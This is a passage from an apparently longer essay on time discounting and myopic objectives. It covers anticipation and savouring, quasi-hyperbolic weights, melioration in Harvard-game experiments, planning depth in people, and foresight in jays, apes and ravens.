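Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings without scores exist. His proof uses a mathematical principle that guarantees a ranking exists without constructing one. Jonsson cites a result by Luc Lauwers that no explicit definition can give a ranking that satisfies monotonicity and anonymity and compares every pair of streams, even if all rewards are 0 or 1. An agent could not use a ranking that nobody can write down, so in practice anyone who accepts the two conditions must leave some pairs of streams unranked.

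### Does the plain sum make mathematical sense?

The participant was right to dismiss the plain sum if it has to assign every endless stream a finite total. His argument that finite differences are lost when totals are infinite is less convincing, because an agent can subtract one stream from the other term by term and then add up the differences. The streams u and v both have infinite totals, yet average overtaking puts the difference between them at exactly 1 − c. *Evaluating the Infinite* offers a method for evaluating undiscounted streams whose sums diverge, and argues that being able to handle such infinities undermines a common argument for discounting.

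Subtracting first also lets the agent use a point from the other side of the dispute, that nobody can predict the distant future. If the expected effect of an action halves at every step, from 8 to 4 to 2 and so on, the effects add up to 16, and the agent can act on that number even though the future itself has no finite total. This works only if the effects fade fast enough. An action that prevents extinction may make a difference at every later step, in which case its total effect is also infinite.

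The growing asset and the go lessons are harder cases, because comparing plans doesn't help an agent when every plan has a better one. Discounting gives the go player a best plan for any factor below 1, because his winnings can't exceed 100 a week, but for the asset the factor must be no higher than 1/1.1. Both objectives can fail when opportunities grow without bound, but the plain sum can also fail when weekly winnings are bounded, as the go player's are.

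In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the choice between the objectives matters much less than the dispute suggests. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, so the participant who insisted on discounting could have chosen such a factor and followed the same policy as an opponent who refused to discount.

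## The argument from everyday motives, and the reply from anticipation

In finite problems it makes little difference whether an agent's discount factor is close to 1 or exactly 1, but a factor of 0 describes a very different agent. Everyday behaviour suggests that people are not such agents:

1. People brush their teeth, save and study even when something else they could do would give them more utility now.
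2. News of a delayed consequence changes what people do, even when it changes nothing about the immediate payoffs.
3. An agent with γ = 0 would do neither.
4. Therefore people don't have a discount factor of 0.

The third premise holds because an agent with γ = 0 counts only immediate utility. It never gives up immediate utility for a later gain, and information that concerns only later utility does not change its choice.

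The argument needs only one of the first two premises along with the third, but the second is harder to dispute. A sceptic can say that people brush their teeth only because they like the taste of mint. That kind of answer doesn't explain why a diner puts down her fork when she hears that the mushrooms on it will damage her liver in three days, since the mushrooms taste the same as before.

The argument also depends on how long "now" lasts. O'Keefe (2002), in *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern*, points out that even reaching for a glass of water involves concern for the future, if only the next few seconds. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a myopic agent would never reach for the glass. If each step lasted a month, it would drink, cook and go shopping, but it wouldn't save for retirement. Since no plausible "now" lasts thirty years, saving is a better example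 than the glass.

The conclusion leaves room for a lot of impatience. Sung notes in *Time Bias and Altruism* that people often put off dental treatment although this means more suffering in the long run, and suspects that many would prefer a two-day skiing trip this year to a three-day trip in five years. If every day of skiing is equally good, anyone with that preference has a yearly discount factor below about 0.92. But a myopic agent wouldn't care which trip it got, since neither starts today, so the preference still counts against a factor of 0.

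### Pleasure in the thought of the future

A defender of the myopic model can reply that the thought of a future good is pleasant now. The saver enjoys picturing her retirement, and brushing relieves a present fear of the dentist. If brushing reduces comfort by 1 unit and brings 3 units of relief, its immediate utility is 2, and the first premise is false. The second premise is false too, because the news about the mushrooms makes the next mouthful frightening.

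Jeremy Bentham counted anticipation among the sources of pleasure and pain in 1789, and the economist William Stanley Jevons thought people store goods for future use largely to obtain what he called "anticipal pleasure". Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, revived the idea and tested it. He called pleasant anticipation savouring and unpleasant anticipation dread.

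He asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now for each of five outcomes: gaining $4, avoiding a loss of $4, avoiding a loss of $1,000, avoiding a non-lethal 110-volt electric shock, and getting a kiss from a film star of their choice. Each outcome would come immediately or after one of five delays, and the students were to treat it as certain. The payments were hypothetical. The table gives the average payment as a multiple of what they would pay to get the same outcome immediately.

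| Delay | Kiss | Avoiding the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 24 hours | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

As discounting predicts, the sums of money counted for less with each longer delay, and after ten years they had between 21% and 68% of their immediate value. The kiss and the shock did not follow this pattern. Bushong (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics* that if the students were only discounting, each number would be the weight they gave to utility at that delay. But the weight at ten years would then have to be both 0.64 and 1.84.

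The sample was small and the kiss was hypothetical. The peak of 1.78 has a standard error of 0.49, so by itself it isn't clearly above 1. But Loewenstein found the same pattern with more ordinary outcomes. He asked 37 people what immediate payment they would need to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. Someone who discounts should ask for less for a later job. On average they asked for $30 to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year, and only two asked for less when the job was a year away.

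Loewenstein also thought that anticipation depends on how vividly a person can imagine an outcome. He described school districts that strapped learner drivers into a wheeled chair, let it run down a ramp to five miles an hour and stopped it abruptly. The students presumably already knew that crashes hurt, and the chair was meant to make them feel it. He also interviewed people who couldn't save for retirement in the abstract but could save for a particular retirement flat. Both examples support the view that people often don't act on what they know about the future until it makes them feel something in the present. He gives no measure of how well the chair worked.

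### Why savouring is awkward for the myopic model

The kiss experiment is good evidence for anticipation, but it is also evidence against the view that people maximise only immediate utility. Suppose, as in a simple model of Bushong's, that a person's utility in each period is the pleasure of that period plus φ times the pleasure she expects in the next one, and that she maximises the sum of these utilities, discounted by a factor of δ per period. If the kiss gives a pleasure of 1, having it now is worth 1, having it next period is worth φ + δ, and having it the period after is worth δ(φ + δ). With φ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, these values are 1, 1.2 and 1.08, so she prefers to wait one period.

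A myopic agent with the same feelings counts only the current period, so it values the three kisses at 1, 0.3 and 0 and wants the kiss now. Even if it enjoyed looking forward more than it enjoyed kisses, it would want the shortest wait that left something to look forward to. Jevons observed that anticipation grows stronger as the event approaches, so a kiss in three hours should give more pleasure now than a kiss in three days. But the students would pay more for the later kiss. Loewenstein explains that the later kiss comes with three days of savouring, just as a shock in ten years comes with ten years of dread. Only someone who already gives weight to her later feelings would count those days and years.

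Loewenstein added anticipation to a discounted sum rather than replacing the sum with it. He also assumed that people provide for some outcomes, such as retirement, without savouring or dreading them at the time.

### From anticipation to a discounted sum

The defender could drop the kiss and keep the claim about saving and toothbrushing. Let v_t be the utility of what happens at step t, leaving anticipation aside. Suppose that the agent's immediate utility also includes a pleasure or pain for each later event it expects, which fades with distance:

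r_t = v_t + α · E[δv_{t+1} + δ²v_{t+2} + δ³v_{t+3} + …]

Here α measures how strongly the expected future affects present feeling, and δ measures how slowly that effect fades as events get further away. The agent maximises only r_t, so the defender considers it myopic.

Its choices depend on the weights it gives to each v, which are 1, αδ, αδ², αδ³ and so on. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter, a model economists often fit to people's choices, uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. When β = α the weights are identical, so the two agents make the same choice in every situation if they have the same beliefs and can change those beliefs only by changing the facts. The rescued model is therefore a version of the second objective, the discounted sum, in the general form that allows any list of weights. Setting α to 0 brings back strict myopia, and setting it to 1 gives exponential discounting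 with γ = δ.

For any other positive α, the agent is inconsistent over time. Suppose α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 in the earlier choice between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 11. On day 0 the options are worth 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ × 10 = 1.74 and 0.5 × 0.9¹¹ × 15 = 2.35, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. On day 10 they are worth 10 and 0.5 × 0.9 × 15 = 6.75, so it takes the 10. The agent switches because α reduces both rewards by the same factor while both are in the future, but reduces only the 15 on day 10.

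The defender can avoid the inconsistency by letting the agent savour tomorrow's anticipation as well. Suppose immediate utility is v_t + λE[r_{t+1}], where r_{t+1} already includes tomorrow's anticipation. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives v_t + λv_{t+1} + λ²v_{t+2} and so on, which is exponential discounting with a factor of λ and therefore equivalent to the case α = 1.

An agent that feels anticipation and maximises its lifetime total can be inconsistent in the opposite direction. Bushong's example is a saver who lives for three periods, earns no interest, gets logarithmic utility from spending and looks forward to all later spending at full strength. He plans to spend 3/18, 6/18 and 9/18 of his money. When the second period comes, he spends only 5/18, because the pleasure of anticipating that period's spending is now in the past and no longer counts. If he maximised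 only his current feelings, with α = ½ and δ = 1, he would plan to spend a quarter of his money in the second period and then spend a third. Whether people spend less or more than they planned is therefore some evidence about which kind of agent they are.

Real anticipation probably doesn't fit any of these formulas exactly. Loewenstein offered 37 students a French dinner this weekend or next, with meals at home on the other weekends, and 84% preferred to wait. He then added a lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, and 57% preferred the French dinner on the first weekend. No fixed list of weights can explain the change, because the lobster would add the same amount to both options. He suggests that the lobster gives people something to look forward to on the second weekend, so a French dinner does more good on the first. The exact match with quasi-hyperbolic weights therefore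 holds only if anticipated pleasures add up. Even if they don't, the agent's choices depend on future events.

### A pill that changes only the belief

Anticipation depends on what a person believes will happen, and usually she can't choose her beliefs. Another of Bushong's examples is a holiday that is worth its $10,000 price only if the pleasure of looking forward to it for months is included. If the traveller can cancel the day before for a $50 fee, she will, because by then she has already had that pleasure. If she foresees that she will cancel, she can't look forward to the trip, so she doesn't book it. If the trip is non-refundable, she books it and goes.

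Now imagine a pill that gives her the belief directly. It brings a small pleasure, worth 1, and a firm but false belief that her later life will be worth 100. The pill damages her prospects, so her later life will be worth 5. If she refuses it, her later life will be worth 20, as she correctly expects. The three figures for her later life are totals after discounting by δ. Let α and β both be 0.5.

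| | Refuse | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate utility, including anticipation | 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 |
| Discounted value of what will happen | 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 |

An agent moved only by present pleasure takes the pill, and the discounter refuses it. The two agreed on every choice as long as beliefs followed the facts, but the pill breaks that link. The example needs the pill to be harmful, because a discounter who enjoys looking forward to things might well take a harmless one too.

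Nobody has run this experiment, so the argument's force depends on what readers think people would do. Parents would surely refuse a pill that made them certain of their child's safety but put the child in danger. Milder self-deception may be common, however. Bushong discusses people who make themselves optimistic about their income to enjoy the prospect, and then save too little. If people do this, the pleasure of anticipation is one of their motives, though refusing the pill would show that they have others.

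The defender might answer that the parent refuses because the thought of taking the pill is horrible now, while she still knows the truth. That is probably right, but a parent who decides this way gives up an immediate utility of 51 for one of 10, so she isn't maximising immediate utility. She is judging the options by what she believes before she acts, and by that standard the pill is worth 3.5. Her horror is a present feeling, but it depends on the child's real prospects, not on how she will feel once the pill has worked.

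### Motives felt now and motives about now

The myopic model is appealing largely because a motive has to exist at the time it moves someone. A person who brushes tonight to avoid a toothache next year is moved by a wish they have tonight, not by the future toothache, but the wish is still about next year. Likewise, the agent cares now about a discounted sum, although every term after the first concerns a later step.

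The Cyrenaics, a Greek school of philosophy, came closer than most to recommending that people care only about now. In *The Pleasure of Presence*, Roochnik (2024) translates an ancient report that Aristippus of Cyrene "did not toil to procure the enjoyment of things not present". *The Cyrenaics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes the school's doctrine of present pleasure to his grandson. According to O'Keefe, the school held that particular pleasures are the highest good, that happiness matters only because it consists of them, and that nobody should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later.

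O'Keefe reconstructs the Cyrenaics' reasons in two ways. In the first, future pleasures are as good as present ones when they arrive, but planning is so unpleasant and uncertain that a person who ignores the future ends up with more pleasure overall. On this reading, a person follows a myopic policy to achieve a far-sighted objective. In the second, which O'Keefe prefers although the surviving texts don't settle the matter, what is good for a person depends on what she desires at the time. Someone who now desires a healthy old age then has a reason to look after herself, so the Cyrenaics' conclusion also requires that people in fact care far less about distant pleasures than about close ones.

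Neither version helps the reply from anticipation, because the Cyrenaics denied that looking forward to a pleasure is normally pleasant. They also may not have ignored the future entirely. O'Reilly's *Cicero Reading the Cyrenaics on the Anticipation of Future Harms* discusses their advice to imagine coming misfortunes to lessen the shock, which is hard to reconcile with caring only about the present.

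Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) draws the distinction more sharply. It describes a Present-aim Theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires. In one version these are the desires she actually has. In another they are the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. A third version adds that some desires are irrational and that reason may require others. In all three, a present desire can be about the future. A woman who wants her grandchildren to inherit a forest has a reason to plant trees today, even if she will never get any pleasure from it.

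Parfit contrasts this with what he calls the Hedonistic Egoism of the Present, the view that reason requires each person to aim now for her own greatest happiness now. He calls that view absurd. He thinks it can be rational to care more about what is happening at this moment, as people do when they wish the dentist weren't drilling right now, but his theory doesn't require it. He writes about what people have reason to do, so he gives no evidence about what moves them. He does show that the claim that a person acts on her present desires differs from the claim that she acts for present pleasure, and the everyday examples count only against the second.

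### Drives that serve later ends

Another reply, which does not involve anticipation, is that natural selection or habit may have made useful acts pleasant in themselves. People eat because they are hungry, not to avoid starving next month, and someone who has brushed their teeth every night since childhood may feel uncomfortable going to bed without brushing. Potential-based shaping shows that immediate rewards of this kind can, in principle, produce perfectly far-sighted behaviour.

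In the online argument about the three objectives, one participant said his usual answer would be that an organism maximises inclusive fitness, roughly its success in passing on genes through itself and its relatives. He accepted that the question here was what the organism's brain maximises. That can be completely different from inclusive fitness, as with the earlier example of an animal that stores food for the winter without giving the winter any weight.

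Where such a drive exists, the act does not reduce immediate utility on balance, so the first premise fails for that act. Toothbrushing may often be such a case. But the defender must accept that the drive exists because of its later effects, so anyone who wants to predict which acts will feel good must look at what those acts led to in the past.

The second premise still holds, because news doesn't change a fixed drive. Suppose a dentist tells a patient that a new coating on the patient's teeth has made brushing useless. If he brushed for the sake of his teeth, he can stop at once, but if he brushed only because of a drive, he will feel the same discomfort tonight and keep brushing until the habit fades. New ways of reaching an old end provide a similar test. No human ancestor gained anything by opening a pension account, and someone who opens her first one has no habit of doing so. Experiments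 on foresight in animals use the same logic, but the experimenters can't tell the animal what will happen.

News can't be used to tell whether an agent acts from foresight or from anticipation, since a false hope feels the same as a true one. An agent that acts from anticipation would also take the pill. The last row of this table assumes an agent that discounts future utility but is patient enough to brush its teeth.

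| Agent | Brushes | Stops on learning that brushing is useless | Takes the harmful pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, with no drive or anticipation | no | does not apply | yes |
| Myopic, with a fixed drive to brush | yes | no | yes |
| Myopic, with pleasure in anticipation | yes | yes | yes |
| Discounter who weighs what will happen | yes | yes | no |

Real people probably act from a mixture of motives. A patient who believes the dentist may still brush for a week out of habit, which shows that he had a drive to brush but also had other reasons.

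The defender could make the drive more flexible by supposing that selection gave people a general pleasure in whatever they believe will turn out well. A person with that drive responds to the dentist's news and opens the pension account. But her immediate utility now depends on how good she expects her future to be, so she is again the agent with anticipation. She chooses as a discounter would as long as her beliefs follow the facts, and she takes the pill when someone offers it.

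## Experiments that set immediate reward against long-run reward

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether someone brushes her teeth out of habit, for the pleasure of anticipation or out of concern for next year. An experimenter can make one option pay more now and another pay more over the whole session, then see which people choose. In one well-studied family of these experiments, most people favour the option that pays more now, and many still do after hundreds of choices. These results are the best evidence for the myopic model.

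### Melioration

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed that animals shift their behaviour towards whichever option currently has the higher rate of reward. They called this melioration. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives a formal version for two options. Let p₁ be the share of choices that go to option 1, and let v₁ and v₂ be the current rates of reward from the two options. Then

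dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. Option 1's share grows while option 1 pays more, and it settles when the two options pay the same or one of them has taken over completely. Nothing in the equation represents the effect of present choices on later values of v₁ and v₂.

*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the harm of this neglect with the example of someone who eats only hamburgers and caviar, both free, and who enjoys caviar less the more of it she has eaten recently. Suppose a hamburger always gives 4 units of utility, while caviar gives 10 × (1 − c), where c is the share of recent meals that were caviar. If she meliorates, she eats caviar until it is worth no more than a hamburger, at c = 0.6. Every meal then gives 4 units, the same as if she ate only hamburgers. The best long-run share is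 0.3, where caviar gives 7 units and the average meal gives 4.9.

Herrnstein and his co-authors say that rats and pigeons in typical experiments lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards by roughly following this rule.

### The Harvard game

Melioration and maximisation predict the same choices when payoffs don't depend on earlier choices. To separate them, researchers use a task known as the Harvard game, in which the option that pays more now lowers later payoffs from both options. In the version that Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) used in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, each choice wins either 2 cents or nothing. Call the two buttons the immediate option and the long-run option, and let n be the number of the last ten choices that went to the long-run option. The chances of winning are

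Immediate option: 1/3 + (2/3) × n/10

Long-run option: (2/3) × n/10

| n | Immediate option | Long-run option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2/3 |

Choosing the immediate option raises the chance of winning now by 1/3. It also lowers n by one for each of the next ten choices, which reduces the chance of winning by 1/15 each time, or 2/3 in total. A person who always chooses the immediate option therefore wins a third of the time and can expect $5.33 from 800 choices, compared with two-thirds of the time and $10.67 for a person who always chooses the long-run option. The immediate option is better only for the last five choices, when too few choices remain for the later reductions to add up to 1/3.

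Thirty students each made 800 choices and saw the result of every choice and their total winnings. After every ten choices, twenty of them also saw a forecast of what they would win if they continued as before and what they could win with the best strategy. For ten of these twenty, the forecast covered the next 20 choices, and for the other ten it covered the rest of the session.

Students chose the long-run option 38% of the time without forecasts, 46% with the short forecast and 55% with the long one, but individuals varied so much that these differences were not statistically significant. Twenty of the thirty students clearly favoured the immediate option, six favoured the long-run option and four showed no clear preference. Three of the six had seen the long forecast, and all three chose the long-run option more than 90% of the time.

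The team's previous attempt, *Melioration Despite More Information*, told people how much they would have won so far with the best strategy, but nobody adopted it. One flaw was that some participants got this feedback in blocks of ten choices. Always taking the immediate option wins 1/3 of a reward more than never taking it over ten choices, but three rewards fewer over twenty.

Taken at face value, these results imply extreme impatience. A person who understood the payoffs and discounted each win exponentially would favour the immediate option only if her discount factor was below about 0.87 per choice. The 800 choices took roughly 45 minutes, or 3.4 seconds each, so a win one minute away would count for at most 8% as much as a win now. This calculation also assumes that a win counts when it appears on the screen. Participants in such experiments collect their money at the end, so someone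 who cared only about spending it would have no reason to discount one win more than another.

The results don't exactly fit strict myopia either. The student who most favoured the immediate option still chose the other 24% of the time, which a myopic agent that knew the current odds would never do.

### What changes people's choices

Herrnstein and his co-authors varied the game in ways that make no difference to a myopic agent. In one version, every coin was worth one cent, but the time it took to drop depended on r, the share of the last ten choices that went to the immediate option. The immediate option's coin took 4r + 2 seconds and the other option's took 4r + 4. Choosing the immediate option therefore saved 2 seconds now but added 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits. Always choosing it brought a coin every 6 seconds, or 150 in a 15-minute session, while never choosing it brought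 one every 4 seconds, or 225.

In another version, the coins differed in value, at 1.2 − 0.6r cents from the immediate option and 0.9 − 0.6r cents from the other. Always choosing the immediate option therefore earned 0.6 cents a coin, and always choosing the other earned 0.9 cents. The best strategy earned 50% more than melioration in both versions. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the immediate option late in the session.

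| Version | People | Share for the immediate option |
|---|---|---|
| Coin values vary, last 10 choices count | 20 | 31% |
| Waits vary, last 10 choices count | 24 | 78% |
| Waits vary, last 10 choices count (second experiment) | 32 | 85% |
| Waits vary, last 3 choices count | 32 | 46% |
| Waits vary, last 10 choices count, no hint | 12 | 86% |
| The same, with a vague hint | 12 | 73% |
| The same, with an explicit hint | 12 | 40% |

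A myopic agent that could tell which option was better at the moment would score 100% in every row. People meliorated much less when the screen showed the payoff as a number than when they had to judge a wait, and less when their choices affected the next 15 seconds or so than when the effects lasted for 50. In both comparisons, they meliorated less when the later loss was easier to detect.

The researchers distinguish cognitive causes, where people fail to notice the later cost or to work out what to do about it, from motivational ones, where the immediate reward tempts them despite that knowledge. To look for impatience, they ran a version in which each coin subtracted a cent. The slower coin was now better in the short run and the faster coin better in the long run, so an urge to see coins drop would help people choose well. Participants chose the better long-run option about 44% of the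 time when losing coins and 35% when earning them. Impatience predicts a difference in this direction, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The hints are harder to interpret. The vague hint was that repeated choices might change the speed of both payoffs. For the explicit hint, twelve people read which button sped up both payoffs and which slowed both down, yet only three came close to the best strategy, and two still meliorated. When the experimenters asked people why they had ignored the hint, some gave no clear answer, and others said they hadn't fully believed it or had stopped believing it after seeing their results. The explicit hint also left out the size of the effect, so participants still had to judge whether faster coins later were worth 2 extra seconds now. Herrnstein and his co-authors say they disagreed about whether the hint experiment favoured a cognitive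 or a motivational explanation.

### How much could the players have known?

In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) asked what an ideal learner could have found out. They first ran twelve students through the 800-choice game. Seven favoured the immediate option and three the long-run option. They then built a statistical model of a learner that tries to maximise its long-run average payoff. At the start, the learner doesn't know whether payoffs depend on the last ten choices, on fewer or on none. It also doesn't know which of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices lead to the same payoffs, or what those payoffs are. It uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs from the evidence.

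The researchers gave the model each student's choices and results from the first half of the session. For about half of the students, the model calculated that always taking the immediate option was the best long-run strategy. When the model made its own choices, it also came to favour the immediate option. When it chose at random, it needed more than 20,000 trials, equivalent to nearly 24 hours in the laboratory, to learn that the long-run option was better.

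The payoffs at different values of n explain why this takes so long. Someone who chooses the two options equally often has n near 5, where the immediate option wins twice as often as the other. Someone who almost always takes the long-run option has n near 10, where an occasional switch to the immediate option almost always wins. To find the best strategy, a person has to choose one option at least ten times in a row, do the same with the other, and compare the averages. In the simulations, a learner that repeated its last choice three times out of four got an accurate picture in about as many trials as the students had.

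This offers another explanation for a 2012 finding by Ross Otto and colleagues that people who scored higher for impulsiveness meliorated more. Such people may care as much about later winnings as anyone else, but switch more often and so learn less about the game.

However, the ideal learner starts with very little knowledge. It does not favour the simple idea that only the number of long-run choices matters, which a person might guess early on. A version of the model with this idea built in still needed several thousand trials, so some students in both experiments learned faster than the model.

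Sims and colleagues also report that students with more evidence for the long-run option chose it more often over the next 100 trials, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 for most of the session. This is weaker support than it looks, because a student who tends to stay with the long-run option will both gather more evidence for it and keep choosing it. The model shows that a far-sighted person could reasonably meliorate in this game, but a person who didn't care about later wins would too.

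The model Neth and his co-authors used in 2006 has the same ambiguity. It credits each choice with the average reward from that choice and the ones just after it. When it counts only one reward, it quickly learns to meliorate, and it needs to count six or more to learn the better strategy. Even when it counted eight, about 10% of simulated players never found that strategy. Neth and his co-authors interpret the number of rewards counted as a limit on memory, but it could also represent how far ahead the player cares about rewards.

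Showing people the hidden state is a better test, because it informs them without changing what they want. In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) found that visual cues matching the underlying state of such a task helped people resist short-term rewards. In the Harvard game, a row of lights could show n. Herrnstein and his co-authors had tried an arrow that showed the share of recent choices on each side, but they did not tell people what it meant, and it had no clear effect.

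Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, found that also telling people what the other option would have paid each time made them much worse at maximising long-term gains. In the versions of the Harvard game with varying coin values or waits, this information would show people after every choice that the immediate option paid more or paid sooner, but not how each choice affects later payoffs.

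Immediate rewards still seem to sway people somewhat even when they have the facts they need. In *Short-term reward experience biases inference despite dissociable neural correlates*, people drew from urns that won or lost them points, and had to work out from each draw whether an urn was good or bad in the long run. The odds for both kinds of urn stayed on the screen throughout. As the title indicates, the immediate rewards still biased people's judgement.

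Overall, the experiments suggest that people favour immediate reward more because they don't know what they will lose later than because they don't care. If they gave later reward no weight, clearer information about those losses would not change their choices, but it often does. All of these results are compatible with people giving later reward some weight, but less than immediate reward.

### Short search and short-sighted objectives

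A player who doesn't foresee a later consequence makes the same choice as one who foresees it but doesn't care. The first has a short search, meaning that he works through only a few steps before choosing. The second has a short-sighted objective. Suppose one route loses 70 points on the first move and wins 140 on the second, while another wins 20 on each. A player who wants the highest total but looks only one move ahead takes the route that wins 20 on each move, and so does a player who sees both moves but has a discount factor of 0. Pointing out the 140 points changes only the first player's choice.

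In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues asked participants to plan routes through a network of six states, with two exits from each state, where every move won or lost points. People tended to stop thinking a route through once it reached a large loss, even when later gains would more than make up for it. The researchers called this pruning, because it cuts a branch off the tree of possible plans.

In their model, the player keeps searching after each move with some probability, which is lower after a large loss. If the probability stayed at 0.8 after the loss, the route that begins with the loss would be worth −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42 and the other would be worth 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36, so the player would accept the loss. If the probability falls to 0.6 after a large loss, the first route is worth only 14 and the player avoids it.

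The probability of continuing the search enters the sum exactly as a discount factor does, but it measures how likely the player is to think about the next move, not how much he cares about it. A modeller who fitted an ordinary discount factor to these choices could therefore mistake a tendency to stop thinking ahead for impatience. Pruning can still be distinguished from a fixed discount factor, because it reduces the weight of the second move only when the first brings a large loss.

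Board games separate search from objective more clearly, because novices and experts both want to win. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players try to line up four pieces on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a model that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by features such as unfinished rows. The model predicted people's moves, response times and eye movements. The fits indicated that stronger players planned more steps ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones.

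The score at the end of the search serves the same purpose as V(s′) in the formula for an action's value, so a player who judges positions well can account for long-run reward while looking only two or three moves ahead. A player with a discount factor of 0 would ignore this score.

How far ahead people plan also depends on how well they understand their surroundings. According to *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (2026), children and adolescents form coarser models of how an environment works than adults do, but like adults, they plan further ahead when they are more confident in their model. This makes sense if a long forecast from a poor model is of little use, as Jiang and colleagues showed for artificial planners. The same person can therefore look far-sighted in a familiar task and short-sighted in a new one without any change in what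 she wants.

### A short-sighted rule with long-run success

Animals often choose a small reward soon over a larger one later, even when this lowers their total intake. David Stephens and Dick Anderson (2001) proposed that the rule behind such choices works well in the situations that foragers usually meet. They tested captive blue jays on two versions of the same economic problem.

Suppose a bird can get a small reward of 2 food items after 5 seconds or a large reward of 4 items after 20 seconds, with a gap of 30 seconds before each new trial. The small reward brings 2/35 = 0.057 items per second in the long run, and the large one brings 4/50 = 0.08. A short-sighted bird ignores everything after the next food delivery, including the gap, and picks the option with the most food per second until then. If it chooses at the start of the trial, it compares 2/5 = 0.4 with 4/20 = 0.2 and takes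 the small reward, which brings less food in the long run.

The other version resembles feeding in a patch of food. The bird always gets the first 2 items after 5 seconds and then decides whether to stay or leave. Staying brings 2 more items in 15 seconds, or 0.133 per second. Leaving brings the next 2 items after a 30-second gap and another 5 seconds, or 0.057 per second. A bird following the same rule would now stay, which is also best in the long run.

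The agreement isn't an accident of these numbers. Let the small amount be A₁ after t₁ seconds, the large amount A₂ after t₂, and the gap τ. The rule tells the bird to stay if

(A₂ − A₁)/(t₂ − t₁) > A₁/(τ + t₁)

The long-run rate from staying is A₂/(τ + t₂). It combines the food and time of a short visit with the extra food and time of staying longer, so it exceeds the rate from short visits exactly when the extra food comes at a higher rate than short visits provide. A bird that looks no further than its next food stays under the same condition, so in the patch version it chooses as well as one that maximises intake over its whole life.

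The jays came close to the best long-run choice in the patch version and did worse when they had to choose between the two rewards at the start. The short-sighted rule predicts both results. Natural selection could have favoured this rule because wild foragers more often decide whether to leave a patch than choose between two separate delayed rewards. The rule isn't strictly myopic, since it takes account of the time until the next food arrives.

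Rats can also give up immediate reward to perform better later. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, rats had to identify what they saw. By responding more slowly than was best for immediate reward, they learned faster and earned more in total. Their choices came close to maximising total reward over the whole learning period, and their response times changed with the prospect of learning more. These results suggest that the rats control how they learn. But a built-in tendency to take more time over unfamiliar things might have a similar effect without any forecast of later reward, much as reward shaping can make a myopic agent explore.

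### Storing food and saving tools

Many animals store food, but they may do so from a fixed drive. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) therefore gave western scrub jays a problem that such a drive would not solve. Over six days, each bird alternated mornings between two compartments, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. Then, one evening, the birds unexpectedly got nuts that they could store in either compartment. They stored about three times as many in the one without breakfast, although they had never been able to store food there before.

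A critic can reply that the birds associated that compartment with hunger, which makes jays store food. In a second experiment, both compartments offered breakfast, but one had peanuts and the other dog biscuits. The birds tended to store each food where they had not been getting it. Hunger can't explain this, since neither compartment left them hungry. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested that jays might instead have an inherited tendency to spread different kinds of food around, which would produce the same choices without any thought of the next morning.

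Apes and ravens don't naturally save tools for an experimenter's apparatus, so an inherited drive is a less likely explanation when they do. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to get food out of a device with a tool. They then blocked the device and let the apes take tools to another room. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back when they could use the device again, which in some tests was the next day. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) reported similar results with five ravens, which chose a tool they could use, or a token they could exchange, to get food up to 17 hours later. They often did so even when they could have had a small piece of food at once.

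In these experiments, however, the animals had already learned that the tool led to food. That association can make the tool attractive in itself, so an animal may take it just as it would take food. Johan Lind (2018) simulated this kind of learning, in which value passes back from a reward to the things and actions that came before it. The simulation reproduced the main results of the ape and raven experiments without any representation of future events.

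Lind's account seriously challenges the claim that the animals imagined the next day, but it doesn't show that their objective was short-sighted. A learner that passes value back from later food to an earlier choice gives weight to later food, though it uses the stored result of past experience instead of searching ahead. One could equally describe it as a myopic agent for which holding the right tool has become rewarding, as with shaped rewards, since both descriptions predict that it takes the tool.

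Researchers can test whether an animal acts on a stored value or a forecast by changing the worth of the reward after training. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for sugar, made the sugar unpleasant to them in a separate session, and then gave them access to the lever again. Rats with moderate training pressed less, which suggests that they connected the lever with what it would bring. Rats with much longer training kept pressing, so the same animal can act on a forecast at one stage of training and from habit at another.

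The tool experiments also do not measure how much an animal discounts. Suppose a raven passed up food worth 1 unit for a tool that would get it food worth 5 units 17 hours later. If it was planning ahead, it gave the later food at least a fifth of its full weight, but if the tool had just become attractive, the choice sets no such limit. A raven that took the immediate food would be just as hard to interpret, because it might have discounted the later reward heavily or failed to foresee it.

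## Measurements of how people and brains discount delay

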